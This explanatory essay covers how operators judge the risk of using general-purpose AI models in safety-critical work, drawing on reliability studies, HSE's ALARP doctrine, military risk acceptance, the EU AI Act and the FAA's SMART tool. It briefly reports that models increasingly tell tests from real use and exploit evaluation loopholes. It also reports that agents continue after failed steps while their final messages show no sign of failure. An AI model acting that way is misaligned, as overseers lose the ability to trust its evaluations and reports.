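# Accepting Bounded Risk When Deploying General-Purpose AI in Safety-Critical Operations

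## General-purpose AI in safety-critical operations

In a safety-critical operation, such as running a nuclear power station, a system failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Organisations that run power stations, hospitals, air traffic systems, spacecraft and weapons have begun to use AI models that nobody designed for such work. These are much the same language models that write emails and computer code for the general public, and nobody can yet show that they are as reliable as the equipment around them. Some organisations defend the choice by arguing that the possible harm is limited and that they can learn what the models are good for only by using them.

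The operator is the organisation that runs the system and decides whether to use AI in it. For a nuclear station, that is the utility that holds the licence. The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and sells access to it. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment, such as the controller that opens and closes a cooling-water valve.

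The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, can summarise an inspection report for a utility and explain a poem to a student. An AI agent is such a model connected to tools so that it can take actions as well as give answers. For example, an agent might read vibration data from a pump and file a work order. The harness is the software and procedures around the model that control what it sees, what it may do, and who or what checks its output before the output takes effect. A harness might let the pump agent read every sensor but hold each work order until an engineer signs it. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "harness" more narrowly, for the part of an agent that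 orchestrates the model and its tools. The wider sense is more useful to an operator because the engineer's signature may matter as much as the software.

Using a newly trained model in a safety-critical operation takes two separate decisions. The developer decides whether to release the model, and must consider everyone who might use it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The operator decides whether to use a released model for one job, in one plant, inside one harness. A model fit for public release can still be a poor choice for drafting switching orders at a substation. The operator therefore decides whether to accept a bounded risk, in which something other than the AI's good behaviour limits the worst outcome.

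### Four roles

An unreliable model can do more harm the closer its output comes to the equipment. In the least direct role, the model finds and drafts documents, as NIVA does for the nuclear industry. In a more direct role, it advises a person making a decision. Clinicians at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, for example, have used a tool built on an OpenAI model that flags possible mistakes during a patient's visit. In the next role, the model writes a whole plan, which people or software check before use. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Anthropic's Claude this way in December 2025 to plan drives for a Mars rover. In the most direct role, the model acts on its own. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that allows a system from Doctronic to renew some routine prescriptions, with doctors reviewing only the early ones.

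As of late 2026, most of the uses operators have disclosed are document work and advice. Producing plans that are then checked is less common, and direct control of operational technology seems rarer still, though armed forces in particular disclose little.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a Princeton group, draw a coarser division in *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which they sent in March to CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. They separate augmentation, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the other 10% may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The first three roles above all count as augmentation, but the reviewer's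 task differs in each. Someone reading a drafted summary can compare it with the original. A clinician with a patient in the room has less time, and checking a long plan can take nearly as much work as writing it.

### Why ordinary assurance fits badly

Engineers have well-tested ways of showing that a device is fit for a safety-critical job. A protection relay, for example, trips a circuit breaker when the current on a line exceeds a set value. It measures one quantity and has two possible responses. An engineer can write down the correct response to every possible current, inject test currents on a bench, and expect the relay to respond next year as it did today.

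DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, requires makers of flight computers to show deterministic behaviour through extensive testing. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite this standard in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, alongside the target that aviation certifiers apply to whole systems, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

Behind such targets lies a precise definition. Classical engineering, as Rabanser and colleagues recount, treats reliability as the chance that a system will do its job, with no failures, over a stated length of time and in stated surroundings. For a system that meets demands one at a time, the chance of failure on the next demand can be written as

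*P*(failure) = Σ *π*(*d*) · *f*(*d*)

where the sum runs over all possible demands *d*, *π*(*d*) is the share of demands that are of type *d*, and *f*(*d*) is the chance that the system fails on one of them. To fill this in, an engineer needs to know what counts as a failure, which demands will arise and how often, and under what conditions the numbers hold. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are ill-defined for AI agents at present.

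Failure is the hardest to define. Nobody can write a complete specification of a good maintenance plan, or of a good summary of a 300-page safety analysis. An agent may also reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, or produce something that looks acceptable but breaks a constraint nobody thought to state. Two competent inspectors could disagree about whether either case counts as a failure.

The demands are also open-ended. Unlike a relay, which receives currents, a language model accepts any text, and an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never listed. Without a settled distribution of demands, *π*(*d*), we cannot average over them.

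A language model can give different outputs for the same input. Models normally pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero removes most of the variation, but not all. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of other customers' requests on the server. A tiny difference in rounding is sometimes enough to change which word the model picks. An operator who buys access over the internet has little control over the remaining variation.

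General-purpose AI also performs unevenly, which Bengio and colleagues call "jagged" performance. If a relay trips correctly at 900 amperes and at 1,100, an engineer will assume that it trips at 1,000. Most testing relies on assumptions of this kind, which are much less safe with language models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 simulated office tasks in five lines of business, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of the retail tasks and 8% of the car insurance tasks, although both require looking up records, following a policy and changing the right entry.

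Vendors also replace their models every few months, and each update can change reliability in ways that an accuracy score does not reveal. In tests by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 65% of tasks at a single attempt, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, completed 58%. An operator who spends a year gathering evidence about one model may find that the vendor has since withdrawn it. Operators also replace relays, but only after decades, and the new relay comes with a data sheet.

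None of this makes assurance impossible in principle. Rabanser and colleagues see these difficulties as a reason to work towards written operating conditions and agreed definitions of failure for agents, and they point out that software reliability engineering began with counting defects.

### What tests of reliability have found

Bengio and colleagues classify both reliability problems and loss of control as malfunctions. Writing in February 2026, they describe systems that answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggle to count objects in an image, reason about physical space, or recover from basic errors in longer workflows. The last two weaknesses matter a good deal in a control room. They also warn that testing before deployment has become harder to trust, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They worry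 that dangerous capabilities will go unnoticed, but the same problem would undermine an operator's acceptance test.

The most systematic source of numbers is the Princeton group's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control judge reliability, found four concerns common to all of them, and turned these into twelve measures.

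| Dimension | What the group measured | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: does the agent behave the same way when run again? | Outcomes, choice and order of actions, and cost, over repeated runs | Agents that can solve a task often fail it on a repeat; they choose similar actions but vary the order |
| Robustness: does it cope when conditions change? | Accuracy after tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models cope well with faults and formats; rewording still causes large drops for some |
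| Predictability: does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Match between confidence and success rate; whether successes get higher confidence than failures | The match has improved; on open-ended tasks, telling successes from failures has mostly got worse |
| Safety: how bad are the failures? | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks a set rule, and how severe the breach is | Newer models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the commonest breach |

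The February version covered 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and late 2025, up to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The group ran them on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, which originally had 50 such tasks before other researchers found errors in 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. The group also reworded the instructions five ways and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Accuracy rose steadily over those 18 months of releases. Overall reliability improved a little on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

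*New Paper*, a summary for general readers by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reports outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%. These scores should be read with some care because the group has since corrected the formula. The original formula divided the variance of an agent's results on a task by *p*(1 − *p*), the largest variance possible at success rate *p*, and subtracted the ratio from 1. When every result is either a pass or a fail, the ratio is the same for any task with mixed results, whether the agent passed one of five runs or four. The score therefore mostly reflected the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, which is useful to know but a cruder measure than it appears.

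On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is a problem for any harness that relies on the model to ask for help when it is unsure.

The group deliberately left safety out of its overall score because an average would give an undeserved high mark to an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. This is a sound decision that operators could copy. The study is a limited guide for them, though, because it used only two benchmarks with one harness each, relied on a language model to judge safety, and included no tasks from a plant, a hospital ward or a cockpit. A later version added models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and still found only small gains over 24 months.

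The best models released since then look more consistent. Li and colleagues gave each model each of their office tasks 20 times and counted a task as reliable only if every attempt succeeded. GPT-5.2 fell from 46% on a single attempt to 12% on all 20, GPT-6 Astra from 58% to 47%, and Claude Opus 5 from 67% to 48%. If Claude Opus 5 had an independent 67% chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on only about three tasks in ten thousand. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks. It completed nearly half the tasks every time and succeeded on a little over a third of its attempts at the rest. This is better for an operator than failures spread evenly across tasks, because the operator may be able to find out which tasks the model does reliably and limit it to those. Other recent models are still erratic. Kimi-K3, the strongest open-weight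 model in the test, fell from 57% to 18%.

The way the attempts failed is less encouraging. Many failed attempts ended normally after the agent made valid changes to the records, and its final message showed no sign of the failure. In the largest group of failures, the agent did not recover from a tool error or a failed lookup, and sometimes continued as if the step had worked.

Scores fall again on harder work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 100 programming tasks in November, with five runs per model on each task. The typical reference solution was 471 lines long. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67% of the available credit and GPT-6 Astra 64%, but on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs. GPT-6 Astra did so on 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 9, so Claude Opus 5.5 was less repeatable despite its higher average. The tasks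 were chosen to be difficult for current models, so the figure of 80 is weak evidence about routine work.

Even dependable models fall far short of what safety engineers would require. In their letter to CAISI, Rabanser and colleagues estimated that autonomous operation in critical infrastructure would likely require 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and wrote that no agent came close. They expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. They concede in their summary that a linear extrapolation of their data would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they do not expect that to happen.

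*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives some reason to be more hopeful. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. The trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar, and METR expects the same at higher success rates. It does not publish a figure for 99% because an accurate estimate would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

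## Tolerable risk and who may accept it

An operator who uses a general-purpose model has to decide how much risk to tolerate. Regulators of nuclear stations and chemical plants have made such decisions for decades and have established terms for them.

*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, decides which risks to allow. HSE defines a hazard as anything with the potential to cause harm, such as a tank of chlorine. A risk is the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something in a stated way, such as the chance that a leak kills a worker this year. HSE acknowledges that a hazard can often be traced back to a more remote cause, and it prefers the description that points to practical controls. For an AI system that advises maintenance engineers, the most useful description is probably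 "wrong advice that somebody acts on", because the operator can check advice before anyone acts on it but has no say in how the developer trained the model.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two definitions of risk used by standards bodies. ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. The second definition suits safety-critical work better because, under the first, a manager could offset a possible death with faster repairs in a single score, and nobody reading the score would see the trade-off.

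Residual risk is the risk that remains after the operator has put its chosen safeguards in place. A residual risk is tolerable if people are willing to live with it to gain a benefit and are confident that it is worth taking and properly controlled. It is broadly acceptable if it is so small that people would regard it as trivial in daily life. HSE insists that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable". Some of the people exposed to a tolerable risk may still object to it, and the operator has to keep reviewing the risk and reducing it where practicable.

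### HSE's three regions

HSE first published its framework for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to work hazards in general. It divides risks into three regions. In the unacceptable region, HSE rules an activity out whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. In the tolerable region, the activity may go ahead if the operator has assessed the risk on the best available evidence, reduced it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and reviews it periodically. In the broadly acceptable region, HSE does not usually ask for further action, although the operator still has a legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions.

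HSE sets its boundaries for risks of death by an individual's chance of dying in a year. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". Below about 1 in a million, a risk is broadly acceptable for both groups.

HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". It derived those limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better. In 1999/2000 the risk of death at work was 1 in 21,438 for construction workers and 1 in 388,565 for service workers. An operator who defends an AI tool because it adds less than 1 in 1,000 to a worker's yearly risk of death therefore has a weak argument.

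A figure for individual risk can also fail to show the risk of an accident that kills many people at once. HSE proposes a separate limit for a major industrial site, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A model that schedules maintenance for every pressure-relief valve at a refinery might come near this limit, while a repair adviser whose mistakes endanger one mechanic at a time would stay far below it.

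### What "reasonably practicable" requires

The leading case on ALARP is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. As HSE recounts in its guidance to inspectors, the judges considered whether it had been reasonably practicable to make the roof and sides of a mine road secure. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was a narrower term than "physically possible". The mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner could omit a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, an article for safety professionals, points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. HSE nonetheless bases its interpretation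 of the modern duty on *Edwards*.

The test puts the burden of proof on the operator. A company that does not know how often its model fails cannot use that ignorance as a reason to skip a check. It also cannot argue that it is unable to afford the check, because HSE disregards a company's size and finances. If several precautions pass the test, HSE expects the company to adopt whichever combination leaves the lowest residual risk, even when a less protective option would be much cheaper.

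HSE inspectors mostly compare what a company does with established good practice, such as an approved code for controlling exposure to a chemical, and a company that follows good practice rarely has to estimate the risk afresh. Where no relevant good practice exists, HSE expects an explicit evaluation of the risk. Language models that draft maintenance plans are too new to have much established practice behind them, so operators most need numerical risk estimates for these models, even though they know less about them than about their other technology.

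HSE has no formula for how much disproportion is "gross", but says the factor should rise with the risk. Separate HSE guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, a precaution may cost up to three times its benefit before the company can rule it out. For the public, the factor is two for low risks and ten for high ones. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* adds that a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk and is not an ALARP argument by itself.

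### A worked example

Apart from HSE's own values, the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a factory employs 50 mechanics and uses a language model to advise them on repairs. The model gives 2,000 pieces of advice a year, of which 1 in 500 is dangerously wrong. An engineer reviews all of it and misses 1 in 50 of the dangerous pieces. One in 100 of the missed ones kills someone. Then

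expected deaths per year = 2,000 × 1/500 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.0008

or one death in 1,250 years. If the mechanics share the exposure equally, each faces an added risk of 0.000016 a year, which is 1 in 62,500. This is far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 but 16 times the broadly acceptable level, so the factory has to show that the risk is ALARP. It should also add this figure to the mechanics' other risks, because HSE does not want companies to consider hazards in isolation.

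The factory now considers a second review of every piece of advice, which would cut the risk tenfold and so prevent 0.00072 deaths a year. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of one fatal injury at £2,264,000, about three quarters for the human loss and the rest for lost output and other financial costs. The second review's benefit is therefore worth about £1,630 a year. If the review takes five minutes per piece and the reviewer costs £60 an hour, the factory would pay £10,000 a year, about six times the benefit. Multiplying the benefit by a factor of three for risks to workers brings the most the factory has to spend to about £4,900, so it could argue that the second review is not reasonably practicable.

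HSE's inspectors might well reject this argument. According to their checklist, some inputs to such a calculation can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. A cost that exceeds the threshold by less than that factor is not compelling evidence against a precaution, unless the company has already used the most pessimistic value. Here the cost is twice the threshold. The calculation also leaves out non-fatal injuries, which HSE values at £45,600 each when the victim misses a week or more of work. And the factory could limit the second review to advice on pressurised or high-voltage equipment, which would cost less and might prevent most of the deaths.

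Larger errors in the guesses change the answer completely:

| Error in the guessed rates | Deaths a year | Yearly risk per mechanic | Yearly benefit of second review | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0008 | 1 in 62,500 | £1,630 | 6.1 |
| One rate is really ten times lower | 0.00008 | 1 in 625,000 | £163 | 61 |
| One rate is really ten times higher | 0.008 | 1 in 6,250 | £16,300 | 0.6 |
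| Two rates are really ten times higher | 0.08 | 1 in 625 | £163,000 | 0.06 |

The estimate is a product of rates, so an error in any one of them changes it by the same factor. If the engineer misses 1 dangerous piece of advice in 5 instead of 1 in 50, the second review costs less than the harm it prevents, and the factory cannot justify leaving it out. If the model is also wrong ten times as often as the factory thought, each mechanic's risk passes 1 in 1,000, and no cost-benefit argument could justify the adviser as it stands.

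The miss rate is probably the least certain of the guesses. A reviewer easily spots advice that looks odd, so the dangerous advice that gets through will tend to be well written and plausible. Many of the failures that Li and colleagues recorded in office tasks were just as hard to notice. A factory that tested its engineer on ordinary mistakes could easily underestimate how many of these subtler ones the engineer would miss.

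The factory could also switch the adviser off. HSE's rules for hazardous substances put avoiding a substance ahead of controlling it, and the same reasoning applies to software. Removing the adviser would prevent all 0.0008 deaths a year, which is worth £1,811, or about £5,400 after applying the factor of three. The factory should therefore remove the model if it saves only £4,000 a year, but this argument gives no reason to remove it if it saves £400,000. The comparison assumes that mechanics working without the model make no fatal mistakes, so it makes the old way of working look safer than it is.

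### ALARP for complex models

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, apply the principle to machine learning. Some of the group work at HSE and others at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. They define model risk as the expected harm from incorrect or misused outputs:

*R* = Σ *P*(*s*) · *P*(*o* | *s*) · *I*(*s*, *o*)

The sum runs over every true situation *s* and every output *o*. *P*(*s*) is the chance that the situation arises, *P*(*o* | *s*) is the chance that the model gives output *o* in that situation, and *I*(*s*, *o*) is the resulting harm or cost, with benefits counted as negative. Unlike the formula for the chance of failure on the next demand, this one weights each failure by its consequences. A model whose outputs nobody uses carries no risk beyond the money spent on it, so Di Francesco and colleagues tell operators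 to start by listing the decisions that rely on the outputs.

Di Francesco and colleagues tested a neural network that inspects X-ray images of welds. It sorts them into four classes: sound, cracked, porous (containing gas bubbles), or lacking penetration (the weld metal does not fill the joint). Using 246 images, they compared three ways of working. In the first, an inspector examines every image for £350 each and is assumed never to make a mistake, which is unrealistic but sets the hardest standard for the model to beat. In the second, only the model classifies the images. In the third, the inspector also examines any image that the model flags as a possible crack or lack of penetration. The expected cost of each approach includes inspection, repairs and the consequences of any defect left in place.

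| True state of the weld | Inspector | Model alone | Model, with inspector for suspected serious defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lacking penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

Using the inspector costs least when a weld has a defect, because missed defects are expensive. For sound welds, the mixed method is cheapest because the inspector prevents some needless repairs. If the three kinds of defect are equally common, the mixed method has the lowest expected cost once more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound.

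Operators should be wary of copying this mixed method, because the inspector sees only the welds that the model has flagged. In the test, the model made the most dangerous mistake, passing a cracked weld as sound, on 2 of the 64 cracked welds, and the mixed method would let both through. Human review here mainly saves money on false alarms.

The row for lack of penetration shows how the method handles limited evidence. The model classified all 60 such welds correctly, but the estimated cost still includes the chance that it will miss one. Di Francesco and colleagues start by assuming that all four outputs are equally plausible, then update on the test results. This gives an estimated chance of 1 in 64 that the model will classify the next such weld as sound. They assume that a failure costs roughly £97,500 on average, so this chance adds about £1,500 to the expected cost per such weld.

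They also calculate the value of further testing. For 100 images of welds that lack penetration, perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107, because the three methods cost nearly the same and better information could change the choice. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, since no plausible result would change which method is best. Operators should therefore test where the result could change a decision, which is not always where they are most uncertain.

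Di Francesco and colleagues are less convincing when they say that model risk is ALARP once further testing costs more than it is worth, because that is only a break-even point. Under *Edwards*, a company can stop only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the only benefit of testing were workers' safety, HSE's rule of thumb would put the spending limit nearer £15,000 than £5,000.

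### When nobody knows the probabilities

The weld model has, in effect, four possible inputs and four possible outputs. The demands on a language model are open-ended, so nobody can draw up the table of situations and outputs, let alone fill it in. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most risk management standards for AI date from before general-purpose models, and that the field still lacks a stable scientific consensus. The objection to ALARP is therefore that it requires probabilities nobody has, and that operators will invent them. Di Francesco and colleagues themselves quote a warning from an official British review of the 2008 crash, which found that mathematical sophistication in banks had ended up "providing false assurance".

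They do not discuss general-purpose AI, but their method suggests a reply. An operator has to state how uncertain it is about a probability and count that uncertainty against the model, but it does not have to know the probability itself. If the test had included only 10 welds that lacked penetration, all correctly classified, the same formula would have put the chance of a miss at 1 in 14 instead of 1 in 64, and the comparison would have strongly favored the inspector. The estimate falls as evidence accumulates. When the developer retrains the model or conditions in the plant change, the operator has to reassess the risk.

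This reply works for uncertainty about the numbers in the table, but not for situations that nobody thought to include, and with a language model these may be the ones that matter. An operator can partly solve this problem by narrowing the model's job. If the factory's adviser may only choose from 40 approved repair procedures, engineers can list its outputs and test it on past repairs from the plant's records, which they couldn't do if it were allowed to write anything.

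The missing probabilities are a stronger argument against deploying than against ALARP. Since the law puts the burden of proof on the operator, an operator with no idea of the risk has not shown that a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate. HSE also holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay preventive action. An operator who cannot estimate how often a model will fail can still try to limit the harm a failure can cause.

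### Who signs for the risk

HSE's regions limit how much risk may remain, but an operator also needs a rule about who may accept that risk on everyone else's behalf. In the US military, this depends on the size of the risk. Under *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the Department of Defense's system safety standard, engineers rate each hazard for severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and for probability, from improbable to frequent. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level of low, medium, serious or high.

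A separate instruction specifies which official may accept each level of risk. The program manager, who runs the project, may accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to a program executive officer, who oversees a group of projects. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, the most senior procurement official in a service such as the Navy. The official must accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to it. A representative of the system's users must formally agree before the official accepts a serious or high risk, according to the passage of the standard reproduced in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*.

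Any hazard that could kill someone counts as catastrophic. The matrix rates such a hazard as serious if its probability is remote and as high if it is occasional. If the factory in the worked example were a naval dockyard, underestimating one rate by a factor of ten could therefore wrongly leave the decision to the junior official, who is likely to be under the most pressure to deliver on time.

Two further rules in the standard suit AI well. First, training, warnings and protective equipment can never move a hazard into the "eliminated" category. An instruction telling a model not to recommend dangerous repairs is at best a warning. Second, when accident reports or users' experience show that a risk is higher or lower than officials believed, someone must accept the revised risk. In practice, an acceptance covers one configuration of a system in one operating environment. Each new version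 of a language model is a new configuration, and operators probably seldom get a new acceptance signed when the vendor updates the model.

However, every official who signs works for the organisation that wants the system. The users' representative speaks for the sailors but not for the people who live beside the dockyard.

### Acceptable risk under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider is the first to judge whether the remaining risk of a high-risk AI system is acceptable. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. It must reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" and add controls for those it cannot eliminate. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds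 set beforehand. The current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 9* page.

The article gives no figure for an acceptable risk and no equivalent of gross disproportion. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* argued that the Commission's original draft was unworkable, and that the law should take account of reasonableness, costs and benefits, and the views of the people affected. Legislators softened the draft, which had required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", but "technically feasible" still sounds closer to Asquith's "physically possible" than to his "reasonably practicable". Read literally, the Act demands more than ALARP in the design of a system but gives much less guidance on when the provider may stop reducing risk.

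Under another article of the Act, an operator that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes a provider and takes on the provider's duties. A water company that turned a chatbot into a safety component of its pumping network, for example, would itself have to judge the residual risk of the resulting system.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Until those dates, operators in the EU who accept such risks do so mainly under older laws on product safety and work.

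### Experiments on the public

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel starts from the people who bear the risk. He argues that nobody can reliably predict what a new technology will do to society, so introducing it is an experiment on the people it affects. Medicine already has principles for experiments on human subjects: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, and be just. Van de Poel turns these into sixteen conditions for introducing new technology.

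Many of his conditions concern harm and learning. The experimenters should have no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. They should contain the risks as far as reasonably possible, monitor what happens, scale up deliberately, and be able and willing to stop. Society should have reason to expect a benefit, and it should be clear who is responsible for what. Other conditions concern the subjects. They should know about the experiment, have some influence over how it is set up and run, and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment. Hazards and benefits should be distributed fairly, vulnerable people should have extra protection, and the experimenters should be able to reverse any harm or else compensate for it.

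An operator can meet most of these conditions without knowing how often a model fails. They also include requirements that ALARP lacks, such as consent. However, there is no rule for trading one condition off against another, and a determined official could probably claim to have met most of them.

A recent example from air traffic management shows how they work in practice. On 21 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) at the three major airports that serve Washington, D.C. The software costs $875 million, as Texas Public Radio reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). It analyses planned flights, weather and congestion, and proposes changes to routes and schedules. Press reports describe software for optimising routes, similar to a product that its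 maker, Air Space Intelligence, already supplies to airlines, and do not show SMART to be a general-purpose model. The launch therefore provides little evidence about how reliable language models are, but the argument over who agreed to it would apply equally to them.

Don Beyer, a congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, said the FAA should not use his constituents "as guinea pigs" for an unproven system. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not judge its effect on controllers. FAA and Transportation Department leaders replied that the tool would not replace controllers. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the company that makes SMART, told KUNR in an interview for *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the machine never makes a decision. The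 tool advises the traffic managers who plan flows across the whole airspace, and controllers still keep aircraft apart.

SMART does fairly well on van de Poel's conditions about harm. Because controllers remain responsible for separation, a poor recommendation seems more likely to cause delays than a collision, although a bad enough plan could send too many aircraft into one controller's sector. Starting at three airports is a deliberate limit on scale. Airlines such as Alaska had already used a similar product, so the FAA had some experience with it before involving the public. It is much less clear from public accounts what evidence would justify adding a fourth airport or withdrawing the tool from the first three.

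The pilot does worse on the conditions about consent. Officials announced the launch, so anyone who follows the news could know about it. But a resident of northern Virginia cannot easily withdraw by choosing another airport, since all the region's major airports are taking part. Any benefits will go to airlines and passengers across the country, while travellers around Washington are the first exposed to any faults. The project does have democratic oversight, since the FAA answers to elected politicians and its administrator had discussed traffic management at a Senate hearing earlier in the year. Beyer's objection was part of that oversight and had some effect. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported that by 2 October Beyer had spoken with the administrator and said the conversation had eased some of his worries.

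The officials' answer that people keep the decisions is relevant to how much harm SMART can do, but it does not address the union's point. Controllers will handle the traffic that SMART helps arrange, often on mandatory overtime because the FAA is short thousands of controllers, and they know which plans are hard to carry out in bad weather. The US military would need the users' formal agreement before accepting a serious risk. The FAA could ask the union for a similar agreement before extending SMART beyond Washington.

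## The arguments for accepting risk in order to learn

ALARP concerns how far an operator must reduce a risk, and van de Poel's conditions concern how it should treat the people exposed. An operator also needs a reason to take the risk at all. Those who adopt general-purpose AI early tend to give two: waiting has a cost, and nobody can learn to use the models well without using them. Their full argument has five premises:

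1. The AI brings a real benefit, so delay has a cost.
2. The operator can learn some of what it must know only by using the AI.
3. The harm while it learns is bounded.
4. The operator will act on what it learns.
5. The operator treats the people exposed to the risk fairly.

Therefore the operator has good reason to begin limited use now.

Suppose a water company wants to try an agent that schedules pump repairs. Let *B* be the expected benefit during the trial, *V* the value of what the company will learn, and *H* the expected harm. The company has a case for the trial if *B* + *V* > *H*. Premise 1 is about *B*, and premise 2 is about *V*, which should include only knowledge the company could not get more safely elsewhere. *V* also depends on premise 4, because knowledge that changes no decision is worth nothing to the company. Without premise 3, *H* could be so large that one overlooked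 accident would outweigh any benefit. Premise 5 does not fit into the sum, because a trial can have a large net benefit and still put all the danger on people who gain nothing from it.

Premises 3 and 4 are factual claims about particular equipment and a particular organisation. The company can check whether a mechanical relief valve would protect a water main from a badly maintained pump. It can also ask whether its managers have ever stopped a project because of bad results, though pressure to deploy may make them less willing to do so next time. Premise 5 is about fairness. Premises 1 and 2 are more general, and people who disagree about early use often disagree about them.

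### What waiting costs

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), a well-known study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, estimated the harm from waiting for safer AI in self-driving cars. It compared what would happen if regulators allowed the cars onto the market as soon as they were slightly safer than the average human driver with what would happen if regulators waited until the cars were nearly perfect.

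RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), a summary for general readers, compares a scenario of early introduction with one of delayed introduction. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios in all, and early introduction saved more lives in most of them over the short term and in all of them over the long term.

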